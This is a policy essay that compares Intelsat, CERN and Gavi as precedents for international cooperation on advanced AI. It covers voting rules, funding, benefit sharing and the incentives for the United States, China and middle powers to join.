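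Competition eventually undid the organisation. Europe's regional system, Eutelsat, began operating in the early 1980s. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. According to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*, about two-thirds of Intelsat's circuits served the Atlantic region, where competitors had most to gain, and COMSAT's business was even more concentrated there. Intelsat's rules prevented it from charging different prices in different countries, so when it cut prices for rich customers, it had to cut them for poor ones too.

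Intelsat's status as a treaty organisation had come to bring it both privileges and constraints. The OECD found that it was exempt from taxes and immune from competition law in 45 countries, and that most of its shareholders were national telephone companies, which also controlled the networks on the ground. But the White House's *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services* reports that Intelsat itself thought its structure kept it out of new markets. With the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to make concessions for goodwill. Congress ordered Intelsat's privatisation in 2000, as Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* describes, and it took place in 2001.

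### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought argues in a 2025 report that AGI resembles satellite communications in having great commercial and strategic value. Most earlier comparisons were with CERN or the Manhattan Project. Intelsat covered the globe within five years of its founding and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite traffic for over a decade. Forethought concludes that a joint project of this kind is possible and can serve both the United States and its allies, but it does not argue that the world should have one.

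The report also describes some conditions as more favourable today. The United States could build satellites without its allies, but it cannot easily build frontier AI without Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers. But more equal partners may hold out for better terms, and the 1964 talks moved quickly partly because Europe was weak.

In January 2026 Forethought published a much more specific plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to governments, companies and individuals.

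The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to build into the models and whether to deploy them, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The founders together would have 67% of the shares, just enough for a two-thirds majority. But only countries could vote. If companies bought all of the 23% of shares on sale, and those shares carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes. It would then only need the consent of five other founders.

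That is a stricter condition than any in the Intelsat treaty, and Forethought adds physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to shutdown switches for the centres, and the models' weights would be encrypted, with each founder holding a part. These safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI. Intelsat had nothing comparable, because the first country to get a working telephone satellite could not use it to overpower the others.

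The plan also differs from Intelsat in that members would have to stop all frontier training outside the project, which makes it a restraint agreement as well as a joint-production agreement. Intelsat's members promised to support a single commercial system, but a breach would have been easy to see because it would have involved satellites in orbit. A secret training run would be much harder to detect.

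AI's military value is a serious obstacle to sharing it as Intelsat's members shared satellite communications. Those governments could run a commercial telephone network together while their armed forces built separate systems. A similar division would be far harder for AI, because a general model that can do research for a drug company can probably also do it for a weapons laboratory. Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to share such technology, and proposes keeping the membership small. This would reduce the risk of leaks, though each additional country with access would still give spies another target. Intelsat's founders dealt with a milder version of the problem by excluding rockets from the sharing rules. Even so, American export controls made it hard for the organisation to get technical information from military systems.

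Private ownership creates another obstacle. In 1962 Congress was creating a company for an industry that barely existed, and the government controlled every American rocket, so even AT&T could not launch a satellite without its help. AI companies already have the models, the researchers and paying customers. Under Forethought's proposal, one or more of them would become contractors and be paid to do training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. The chosen companies might like this, as Hughes and TRW liked Intelsat's contracts. The others would have to give up their current business, and it is not clear what would compensate them.

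Leicht responded to the 2025 report with broader doubts in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. Leicht argues that the United States built organisations like Intelsat when it wanted to lead a bloc of friendly countries, and that it is no longer willing to make even small concessions for that purpose. Like Chatham House, Leicht thinks that the United States can regulate its own AI companies without a treaty, and that secrecy makes inspections hard for both great powers to accept. The American withdrawals from dozens of international organisations in 2026 have since strengthened the argument that the United States will no longer make concessions to lead a bloc.

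Leicht also doubts that governments can build institutions before the dangers are obvious, because they disagree about how important AI is and each will change its mind during years of talks. A compromise about jobs or copyright may be worthless once everyone is worried about weapons. On this view, agreements will come out of crises and will be narrow. Intelsat is a partial counterexample, because the United States went from the 1962 Act to a signed treaty in two years without a crisis in its telephone service. The interim terms let the parties start work before they had settled the permanent ones. But the space race had given American leaders a strong motive, and they did not yet have to consider whether satellites might be dangerous.

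Forethought's 2026 note says that one reason to work out a detailed plan is that an event could suddenly change political opinion, and Leicht also wants experts to have proposals ready for such moments. They differ mainly on what governments would accept in a hurry. Leicht recommends small measures that can stand alone, whereas Forethought's plan is a large package in which the voting rules, the training ban and the safeguards depend on one another. According to the note, American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity than to expect an explosive leap in its abilities, but the project has a better chance if they expect the leap.

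In 1964, the United States gave up future votes partly because it expected Europe to catch up. Forethought concedes that a leader who expects AI to widen the gap may not do the same.

### The rival outside

The United States first invited the Soviet Union to discuss a joint system in February 1963, and Moscow agreed to talk a year later. Chayes recommended delaying the talks until June 1964, when the negotiations with Europe would be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". At the meeting in Geneva, the Soviet delegates objected to an American majority based on telephone traffic, and to the committee's power to set terms for countries that joined late. The Americans replied that whichever country pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years, according to the embassy's telegram in the State Department volume.

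The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. This did Intelsat little harm, because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, Intersputnik remained small, and calls between other countries, such as from New York to Paris, worked just as well without Soviet participation.

China's absence from an AGI project would matter more. Forethought assumes the United States would not accept China as a founding member, so it leaves China out at first but would encourage it to join later. It also leaves out Taiwan, partly to make it easier for China to join. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose AI-related trade with the members. China might accept those terms if it thought it could not keep up, as the Europeans did in 1964. But Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones, so China could decide to race against the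 project instead.

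## CERN: European states build a laboratory together

Twelve European states founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members pay for accelerators, which drive particles to very high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. The United States led this field and encouraged the Europeans to build CERN, but did not join. Several proposals for international work on AI take CERN as their model, so it matters whether the laboratory ever gave a leading state a reason to share.

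### A machine that nobody would buy alone

In 1947 a new accelerator in California began to produce discoveries that European physicists lacked the equipment to match. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) reports that by about 1950 no European government had shown that it would pay the cost of staying at the front of the field. Kowarski, a physicist who helped to plan the laboratory, recalls that several colleagues had learned to work with diplomats while serving as experts on the United Nations commission on atomic energy, and soon began lobbying on their own behalf. Politicians, meanwhile, wanted joint projects that would make European unity visible.

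The physicists had to choose their subject carefully, because governments were happy to spend money on anything atomic but were secretive about atomic energy. High-energy physics was close enough to atomic energy to attract the money and far enough from uranium fission to avoid most of the secrecy.

They also asked for little money at first. Italy, France and Belgium together pledged about $10,000 for the early work. The planning organisation that followed needed $200,000 to $250,000 for 12 to 18 months, and its members would get all the plans and drawings free. Eleven governments signed up in February 1952, and within three months enough had ratified for the agreement to take effect. Kowarski attributes this to the small sums. When governments signed the permanent convention in July 1953, the estimated cost of the first seven years was 130 million Swiss francs, but by then design teams were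 at work and several doubts about the project had gone.

Britain had the best alternative to joining of any member. It was running some high-energy accelerators and planning others, and many of its nuclear physicists doubted that they needed a European one, according to *The past, present and future of UK – CERN collaboration* (2024), by Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC). It therefore remained an observer during the planning stage, though it gave money and took part almost like a member. From January 1953 the head of its government research department played a leading role in drafting the convention, which Britain then signed. Britain could therefore inspect the design and help write the rules before it committed. The design had also improved, because American physicists had just invented a way of focusing the beam that promised two or three times the energy first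 planned.

### What the United States wanted

At a UNESCO conference in Florence in June 1950, the American Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi proposed regional research centres in Western Europe. The State Department had authorised the proposal. The historian John Krige argues in Physics Today (2004) that the proposal served American interests in several ways.

American officials thought their country was best at applying discoveries, many of which came from Europe. The head of the National Science Foundation listed radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin as examples. President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. If Europeans did more basic research, Americans could still use the results. An open laboratory would also let visiting Americans discreetly find out how good other countries'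 scientists were.

Washington also wanted to rebuild West Germany as a barrier to communism without letting it rearm freely. A joint laboratory would revive German physics while restricting it to non-military work. Rabi insisted that the laboratory have no nuclear reactor, because he expected that governments would otherwise put their national interests and their private nuclear dealings with Washington first. The French were promoting a reactor, which would have kept Germany out (Krige, 2005, *CERN's Early History Revisited*).

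Krige was replying there to Schopper, a former head of CERN, who had objected in a letter under the same title that Rabi's declaration mostly summed up what European scientists and politicians had already prepared (Schopper, 2005). Krige answered that he was explaining American policy rather than assigning credit. The two accounts are compatible, since Europeans supplied the plan and the money, while Rabi's speech reassured them that the United States would not obstruct a nuclear laboratory.

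This support cost the United States almost nothing. Rabi asked the Marshall Plan's Paris office for funds and got none. CERN would publish its results, so Americans could read them without paying for the machines.

### Rules that kept the price down

The 1953 convention, printed in the Dutch treaty series as *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953), based each member's payments on its average national income over three years, but capped them at 25% of the cost of the basic programme. The programme was estimated to cost 130 million francs, so no member would owe more than 32.5 million over seven years, or about 4.6 million a year. Without the cap, a country with 40% of the members' combined income would have owed 52 million.

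Large states had other protections. They had to pay only for the basic programme, which consisted mainly of two accelerators. They could withhold information if they thought sharing it would harm their security, and they could give notice to leave once the convention had been in force for seven years. The ban on military work let them keep their weapons programmes separate and ensured that they did not pay for a neighbour's. They also gave up little by publishing openly, because nobody expected to sell the results soon.

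CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), last amended in 1971, gives each member state one vote in the Council, a rule that large states might have disliked. In practice, small contributors understood that they should not outvote the major ones on important financial questions, according to Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who ran CERN in the 1990s and wrote a chapter on it for Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). In 1991 the members made this more formal by requiring that finance committee recommendations also have the support of countries that paid 55% of the contributions, a figure they later raised to 70%. Under the 70% rule, two countries paying 20% and 11% could block a recommendation together. These changes moved CERN some way towards Intelsat's weighted votes, although each state still has one vote in the Council.

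Member states also watch how much of their money comes back through contracts. CERN divides each country's share of contracts by its share of the budget, so a country that pays 20% of the budget and wins 12% of the contracts scores 0.6. When the lowest bid on a new contract comes from a country that scores 1 or more, the two lowest bidders from countries that score below 1 may match it if their own bids were within 20% of it. This helps governments show their industries that they benefit from membership, at little cost to the laboratory.

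### Who got their way later

The right to refuse new projects mattered in 1965. Britain was paying CERN about £3 million a year, and a proposed set of storage rings would have added as much as £1.5 million. According to Hansard (1965), the minister told Parliament that most member states wanted an early agreement but that Britain was still considering whether to take part.

In the 1980s Britain threatened to leave CERN. *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN* (Stevenson) described a squeeze on the whole British science budget. Britain made an outside review of CERN's management a condition of staying. The reviewers' most urgent advice was to cut 500 of the 3,500 staff within two years, but *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings* (Turney) pointed out that paying people to leave would cost more at first. Britain had closed its own large accelerator in 1978,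 so its alternative to CERN was mainly to do less particle physics. Even so, the threat got it a review, because CERN would have lost one of its largest contributors.

The United States became a contributor only after it cancelled its own Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, which was meant to be the leading machine in the field. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) the following year and invited other countries to help. Non-European countries that gave at least 15 million Swiss francs became observers with a right to take part in decisions about the LHC, and the United States, Japan, Russia and Israel accepted these terms. These observers could contribute equipment instead of cash, which members could not do with their regular payments. The United States thus got access to the LHC and a say in the project without joining a treaty, taking on a permanent share of the budget or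 having a vote in the Council.

The lack of a treaty left the United States' partners less certain of its funding. Llewellyn Smith notes that when the country joins a project this way, its money normally depends on annual approval, which worries partners who have made long commitments.

Russia had similar rights but could not prevent its exclusion. The Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and later announced that cooperation with Russia and Belarus would end when the existing agreements expired in 2024. CERN lost some researchers, and Russian institutes lost their place in the experiments. Russian physicists could still read the published results, which limited the penalty.

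Money is again the difficulty. CERN wants to follow the LHC with the Future Circular Collider, in a tunnel about 90 kilometres around. As the laboratory has grown, each member's payments have stayed roughly constant or fallen in real terms, so a much larger machine needs either bigger payments or a lot of outside money. In 2024 nobody had committed to building it, according to STFC, and a Council working group was considering how a worldwide group of partners might govern it. Outside countries that paid a substantial part of the cost would probably want more than observer rights. Llewellyn Smith says that major projects need unanimity, although the convention requires the approval of only two-thirds of the members. A large contributor that thinks the price is too high is therefore in a strong position.

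### Easy conditions

CERN's members agreed fairly easily because accelerators were expensive, the results were public and neither companies nor armies had much at stake. An episode from 1958 suggests that agreement is harder when more is at stake. CERN's management proposed a joint study of nuclear fusion, a possible source of energy, with the new European atomic agency, Euratom. Britain had joined CERN for particle physics, but it was well ahead of the other members in fusion, and its delegates resisted a joint programme. The study group stopped after a few meetings, and Britain built its own fusion laboratory. Britain also distrusted Euratom, so its lead in fusion may not fully explain its resistance.

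Frontier AI resembles CERN's particle physics only in its high cost. AI developers keep their methods secret, sell the results and supply armed forces. CERN's history also includes no case of a leading country giving up its lead. The United States stayed out while it had better accelerators, and contributed once it could no longer expect to build the next one itself.

### Pooling safety research

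Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" try to recreate the conditions that made cooperation easy at CERN by limiting the laboratory to safety research. It would develop and publish shared tests, auditing tools and other things that companies may not supply enough of. Writers at Chatham House say in an essay that such a laboratory could also arrange access to several companies' models and compare them, which no single company can do. Supporters such as the computer scientist Holger Hoos hope it would attract researchers who would rather not work for a large technology firm.

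CERN's members built their own accelerators, but an AI safety laboratory would probably not own the most capable AI systems. Its most valuable input would be the companies' models, and it would depend on what the companies chose to share. Some tests might require a copy of a model, which would expose trade secrets and increase the risk of theft. The Chatham House writers also worry that moving safety researchers out of the companies would distance them from the systems they study.

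A company might still take part to gain credibility or help shape the tests. Llewellyn Smith suggests making companies observers or associates rather than full members like governments. This seems workable for modest research. But the United States and China could read published safety results without paying, just as American physicists could read CERN's. They would need another reason to join, such as influence over which risks the laboratory studied.

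### Building models without the leaders

More ambitious proposals would have middle powers build frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries such as Canada, France, Germany and Japan must otherwise either rely on American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers can restrict access or misuse their data, or use less AI and fall behind. The paper, whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposes sharing computing power, data and staff, with a few core facilities and faster decisions than in earlier international projects.

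By one estimate, the six G7 countries other than the United States together had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025. That was about 7% of the United States' total, which was equal to 1,079,000 chips. China's was equal to 231,000. The figures come from Epoch AI's data set, which is incomplete and now retired, so the ratios are more useful than the totals.

The memo's cost projections look more encouraging. The most expensive training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster of chips would cost $20.6 billion. The European Union has committed over €20 billion to AI computing, including five sites with at least 100,000 chips each. But a developer also has to pay for failed runs, experiments and the next cluster, and the memo acknowledges that keeping up would require much more investment. Its notes also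 cite higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive of $5–10 billion for a training run by 2026. American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

The claim about talent also needs a caveat. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count would include a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California. Some researchers like this might return for good pay and a project they believed in, but the figure is little help in estimating how many.

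Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Airbus for AI* that CERN is the wrong model for this task because research consortia lack the capital and incentives to make a product people want. CERN's users were physicists who needed its machines, while an AI developer has to win customers. The paper notes that the chatbot from Mistral, France's best-known AI company, had less than 4% of the French market. It proposes a company that would bring together existing national laboratories and firms, as Airbus did with European aircraft makers. The company would start with about four laboratories and existing open models. It would be better placed to win customers, but partners whose firms compete may find it harder to agree than physicists did.

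Neither plan gives the United States or China much reason to join, and neither is really designed to. The Blueprint's main attraction is less dependence on those two countries. It still needs their tolerance, because the necessary chips are largely American, as the Blueprint acknowledges in its notes. In 1950 the US government approved of a European laboratory whose discoveries it expected to use. It has less to gain from a laboratory that would compete with American companies for customers and researchers, although Nvidia would sell more chips.

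In *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website, supporters reply that cooperation need not be directed against the dominant powers. Their example is the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which American and foreign laboratories work together on large models for science. Abecassis and colleagues add that a partnership would be useful even if it never led the field, because it could train people, build up shared data and concentrate on reliable systems for governments and industries that cannot risk errors. They also think that having capable models of their own would give members more influence over international rules.

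This last argument is plausible, and Intelsat offers some support for it, since the Europeans got better terms once they could expect to have their own satellites. A middle-power laboratory could similarly give its members a better alternative to an American-led project, and the United States might then have to offer them more to join. The effect on a pause is less clear, because a pause would require the consent of one more frontier developer. The members could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to stop if the United States and China did.

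Leading companies would have more reason to join if they could no longer afford to train the next model alone. The United States was in roughly that position after it cancelled its collider. There was no sign in the companies' 2025 spending plans that training alone was becoming unaffordable.

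## Gavi: donors, a foundation and vaccine companies

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, pays for vaccines in lower-income countries. Governments made the agreements behind Intelsat and CERN, although a private company held the American votes in Intelsat. Gavi's board includes vaccine companies and a private foundation as well as governments, so its history is a better guide to what a company might want from an international AI agreement. It is less useful for understanding rival states, because no government had to give up a lead in anything to join.

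### A market without buyers

In the late 1990s, children in rich countries routinely received newer vaccines, such as those against hepatitis B and Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis. Most children in the poorest countries did not, and progress with older vaccines had stalled too. *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (Klabbers, 2025) describes this as a market failure. Poor countries could not afford the new vaccines, so companies saw little reason to supply them. At a World Bank summit in March 1998, the drug industry's representative asked why firms should spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an AIDS vaccine when nobody was even buying existing vaccines for developing countries.

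The Children's Vaccine Initiative, founded in 1990, failed to raise enough money and clashed with the World Health Organization (WHO). In 1999, participants at a meeting in Bellagio, Italy, proposed replacing it with a new alliance. The Gates Foundation then told the organisers it might give $750 million, an unprecedented sum in global health. It wanted measurable results and did not want its money to replace existing government funding. The new board first met in October 1999, and the foundation signed a five-year grant a month later. Governments and companies were therefore joining an alliance that already had money when it launched publicly at Davos in January 2000.

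A country that wants a new vaccine applies to Gavi, and independent experts check whether its health system can deliver it. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, then usually buys the vaccine with Gavi's money. The country pays a share of the cost that rises with its income until it pays in full. Gavi combines many countries' orders to offer manufacturers a larger and more predictable market, and hopes for lower prices in return.

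Vaccine prices fell less in Gavi's first decade than it had hoped. It then began to offer firms more certainty. In 2012 two makers of rotavirus vaccine cut their prices by two-thirds after UNICEF paid for some of the supply in advance and extended the contracts to five years. In 2013 an Indian manufacturer agreed to sell a five-in-one vaccine for $1.19 a dose, 45% below the previous year's average of $2.17, in return for a guaranteed volume of sales.

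### Seats and votes

Gavi's board has 27 voting members, and its chief executive attends without a vote.

| Group | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 | 19% |
| Governments of countries that receive support | 5 | 19% |
| WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank | 3 | 11% |
| Vaccine companies (one seat for rich countries' firms, one for developing countries' firms) | 2 | 7% |
| Gates Foundation | 1 | 4% |
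| Civil society and research institutes | 2 | 7% |
| Independent individuals | 9 | 33% |

No group can win a vote alone, and a donor gets no extra votes for paying more. But donors divide their five seats among themselves according to how much each has promised. They can also stop paying, which gives them more influence than their fifth of the votes alone would.

The Gates Foundation has a permanent seat on Gavi's board, whereas private foundations share one at the Global Fund, a similar body for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The foundation had committed $4.1 billion to Gavi by June 2022. Klabbers argues that the seat at least makes the foundation's views visible to others, who can disagree. Its grants to the WHO are less open in this way. Recipient countries have asked for stronger representation and more leadership posts on committees, according to Gavi's *Board papers* (2026), and the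 board is considering this in a review of how it works.

The companies' board seats created a conflict of interest, because the board decides which vaccines to buy. At first, a separate board of private individuals controlled the money, so the companies' representatives seldom voted on their own sales. The two boards merged in 2009. In 2011 the chair asked the manufacturers' representatives to leave the room before a discussion of which new vaccines to fund. They complained that this was too harsh, arguing that they knew how long production would take and that other participants also had financial interests.

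Gavi later adopted a rule that anyone who might receive money as a result of a decision, including the WHO and UNICEF, may stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote. The companies could still learn early what their largest customer in poor countries was planning and argue about it, and donors could say that nobody had voted for their own contract. That seems a reasonable trade, although a company still has some influence without a vote if it can explain to the board why a cheaper rival will be late.

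### Why Pfizer accepted a price cap

Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis, and in the 2000s they killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year. Gavi tried to speed up the supply of pneumococcal vaccines with an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product on set terms if companies make it available. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to it. Companies had to sign ten-year contracts and charge no more than $3.50 a dose. They would receive another $3.50 a dose from the fund for roughly the first fifth of their supply.

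GSK and Pfizer signed in March 2010. Each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, or 300 million over the contract. Each company's annual supply was 15% of the scheme's target of 200 million doses a year, so each could draw 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

| Doses under one company's first contract | Most the company could receive per dose | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First 64 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
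| Next 236 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| All 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

Pfizer was charging around $100 a dose in the United States at the time. It could accept $3.50 because the cap applied only to sales in the countries Gavi supported. Few people there could have paid the American price, so the cheap doses took almost no sales away from the expensive ones. The cheap doses were also hard to smuggle into American clinics.

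The top-up also reduced the risk of building more capacity. Suppose a new production line costs $200 million and each dose costs $2.50 to make (both numbers are invented). At $3.50 a dose, the company earns $1 on each and has to sell 200 million doses to recover its investment, which takes almost seven years at 30 million a year. With the top-up, it earns $4.50 a dose at first and recovers its investment in about a year and a half at the same rate of sales. The price cap protects buyers by preventing the company from raising its price after it collects the subsidy.

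Companies also had to believe that the donors would pay. The World Bank held the contributions and put the donors' pledges on its own balance sheet, so manufacturers did not have to rely on a donor such as Italy to budget the money several years later. This addressed Barrett's objection that someone has to make sure that those who promise side payments pay them.

In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated that the programme had immunised over 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. These figures cover the vaccine's whole effect, including its effect on children who would have received it without the fund. As a rough comparison, the economists used the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such fund and spread more slowly in Gavi's countries. A comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence of the fund's effect,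 particularly as rotavirus vaccines had their own supply problems. Kremer was also not a neutral judge, because he had helped to develop the idea of advance market commitments.

Critics such as the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said that the fund overpaid two large incumbents. Pfizer and GSK had developed their vaccines for rich countries and would have wanted to sell them anyway. They received most of the money. The third company to sign, the Serum Institute of India, did so only in 2020 and charged $2 a dose, while the other two charged around $3.

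Defenders reply that the fund was paying these companies for capacity, because a firm with a finished vaccine and a factory sized for Europe and America still needs a reason to build a bigger one. Donors also did not know the companies' costs, and too low an offer might have delayed the vaccine by years. If the $1.5 billion top-up saved all 700,000 lives, it cost about $2,100 per life. If it saved only a tenth of them, it cost about $21,000 per life, which governments of rich countries would still consider very cheap. The donors probably paid more than they had to, but the scheme may well have been worth it.

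### COVAX and the scarce vaccine

In 2020 there was not enough Covid-19 vaccine for everyone, and the countries that could pay most wanted it first. Gavi, the WHO and CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemics, set up COVAX to buy vaccines for the whole world. Richer countries could pay to reserve doses for part of their population, and donors would pay for doses for 92 lower-income countries.

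Many rich states joined COVAX, including Britain, Canada and Japan. Nobody yet knew which vaccines would work, so a share in many candidates insured them against backing the wrong ones. But the same governments signed contracts directly with manufacturers, often earlier and for many more doses. Canada ordered enough to vaccinate its people several times over and still took some doses from COVAX in 2021. The United States stayed out until a new president took office that year and pledged $4 billion.

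COVAX had less money early on and ended up behind these buyers in the queue. Its main early supplier was the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back vaccine exports for months.

| | Doses |
|---|---|
| COVAX's target for the end of 2021 | 2 billion |
| Delivered by mid-January 2022 | 1 billion |
| Delivered by the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023 | almost 2 billion |

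Many of the doses COVAX delivered were surplus that rich countries had donated. It got vaccines to countries that would otherwise have waited longer, and it might have done better if donors had paid sooner. But it never persuaded a rich government to wait its turn, and no rule required one to. Joining required little of these governments and left them free to buy doses elsewhere, so they joined and also bought their own.

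The same could happen with a promise to share advanced AI. A government might sign it sincerely while AI was plentiful, then keep the best systems at home in an emergency. The pneumococcal scheme was not tested in this way, because companies could expand production and children in richer countries already had the vaccine.

### The United States stops paying

Gavi raises money every five years. For 2026–2030 it sought $11.9 billion. According to DevelopmentAid's *Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance unveils plans for next 5-year period*, the Biden administration had promised at least $1.58 billion of that, or about 13%. At the pledging summit in Brussels in June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, announced that the United States would give nothing more. He said Gavi ignored vaccine safety, but he gave no evidence.

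Other donors pledged over $9 billion. Africa Confidential reported that Britain's $1.7 billion was more than Gavi had expected and that the Gates Foundation gave $1.6 billion. Devex's *A $3B funding shortfall leaves Gavi's board trying to fill the gaps* put the total higher, at $9.5–10.5 billion, but reported that internal estimates of the programme's cost had risen to $13 billion. In July the board cut planned spending to $10 billion. WHO and UNICEF then lost about 30% of their funding from Gavi, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF*.

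The United States also lost its board seat. A spokesperson told Devex for its January 2026 *Scoop* that donors allocate their seats by financial commitment, and the United States had not made one. Losing one of 27 votes probably wasn't why the United States came back. Congress had continued to set aside money for Gavi, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited Congress's concerns in June when he said it was time to re-engage.

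In July 2026 the administration released $600 million that Congress had approved for Gavi for 2025 and 2026. KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort* reported the State Department's explanation that Gavi had promised to work towards replacing vaccines that contain a mercury-based preservative. Kennedy had objected to the preservative, although many studies have found no safety problem with it. The United States expected its seat back and would judge any further support on Gavi's performance and reforms. Teknisk Ukeblad's *USA frigir midler til vaksinealliansen Gavi umiddelbart* reported that the United States also refused to let its money pass through Gavi to the WHO.

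The United States therefore got Gavi to change which vaccines it buys by withholding money. Britain's threat to leave CERN in the 1980s had a similar effect, but CERN's reviewers at least looked for real savings, while Gavi gave way to a safety claim that lacked good evidence. A large donor can demand a lot from an organisation that depends on voluntary payments, even if it has only one seat.

Gavi has survived on a smaller budget. In July 2026, *Financial Update, Including Forecast* (Sidwell and Note, 2026) forecast both income and spending of $10.2 billion for the five years. Gavi's *Resource Mobilisation Update* (2026) counts over $9 billion as secured. This includes about $1.6 billion in existing resources, such as investment income and money left from the previous period, and another $1.6 billion in pandemic funds that donors agreed to reuse, which leaves about $5.8 billion in new commitments.

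Seven countries, including Indonesia, Singapore and Morocco, have become core donors for the first time. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has offered up to $214 million for malaria vaccines. But in late November, *Gavi at Crossroads* (Patnaik, 2026) still described a funding crisis and growing opposition to vaccines. Gavi's board was due to meet again on 9–10 December.

The World Bank backed donors' pledges to the pneumococcal fund, so manufacturers could rely on them when building factories. Gavi's ordinary pledges, by contrast, depend on each donor's politics. A country that gave up its own AI programme in return for yearly payments or access to foreign models would want a promise backed in the way the pneumococcal pledges were.

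### Sharing AI on Gavi's pattern

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho and colleagues suggested a public-private body of this kind, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy advanced systems and distribute them to countries that the market served badly. They recognized that poor infrastructure and a lack of training might limit the benefits, and that wider access to powerful systems could be dangerous. Both concerns are still reasonable, but companies have since done much of the distribution themselves. By January 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and some models were free to download.

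Access to computing power is still very unequal. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, an undated draft on the website of a Brazilian technology institute, proposes a fund modelled on Gavi. Governments, companies and charities would pay into it, regional centres would provide computing power and training, and recipient countries would cover more of the cost as they grew richer. The fund could also issue "compute bonds", much as Gavi's finance arm sells bonds backed by governments' long-term pledges so that the money can be spent at once.

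The comparison is weakest on buying power, which was Gavi's greatest strength. Gavi helps to vaccinate more than half of the world's children, so manufacturers can hardly ignore it as a customer. Poor countries have very little of the world's computing power, so Nvidia would have no need to offer them a two-thirds discount. When chips are scarce, as Covid-19 vaccines were in 2021, each one that goes to a regional centre is one that a richer customer cannot have. A country also needs new chips every few years to keep up, so it might never reach the point of paying for them itself.

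The alliance would bring in countries that cannot build frontier AI, and they do not need much persuading. The United States and China would have a reason to join mainly if they were competing for those countries' support.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines that possibility, defining benefit sharing as efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. A leading state or company could share the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, or some of the profits. It might do this to help poor countries, but also to win allies, find customers or get other countries to accept safety rules.

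In the last case, benefit sharing is a side payment. A country would have access to advanced AI only while it followed agreed safety standards. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered help with civilian nuclear technology. Expecting a share of the winner's gains could also make a country less afraid of coming second, which would give it less reason to take risks to win.

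What the leader shares can affect whether a lagging country races. Suppose winning an AI race is worth 10 to the laggard, and racing costs it 2. With a 10% chance of winning, it expects to gain 1 and stays out. If the leader shares its training methods and this raises the laggard's chance to 30%, the laggard expects to gain 3 and has a reason to race. If the leader instead pays it 1.5 for as long as it stays out, staying out is better whether its chance of winning is 10% or 30%. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology can also intensify a race by narrowing the gap. Sharing money or access to finished systems looks safer, although a finished system may help the laggard with AI research.

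They also list reasons why benefit sharing might fail. It may be unnecessary if AI spreads by itself, or impossible to agree on. Leading states may keep the most valuable benefits and use the rest to coerce states that depend on them. The American conditions on Gavi's money are a mild example of such coercion. A country that had closed its AI laboratories in return for access would be much worse off than Gavi if the supplier withdrew that access, because it could not quickly rebuild the laboratories.

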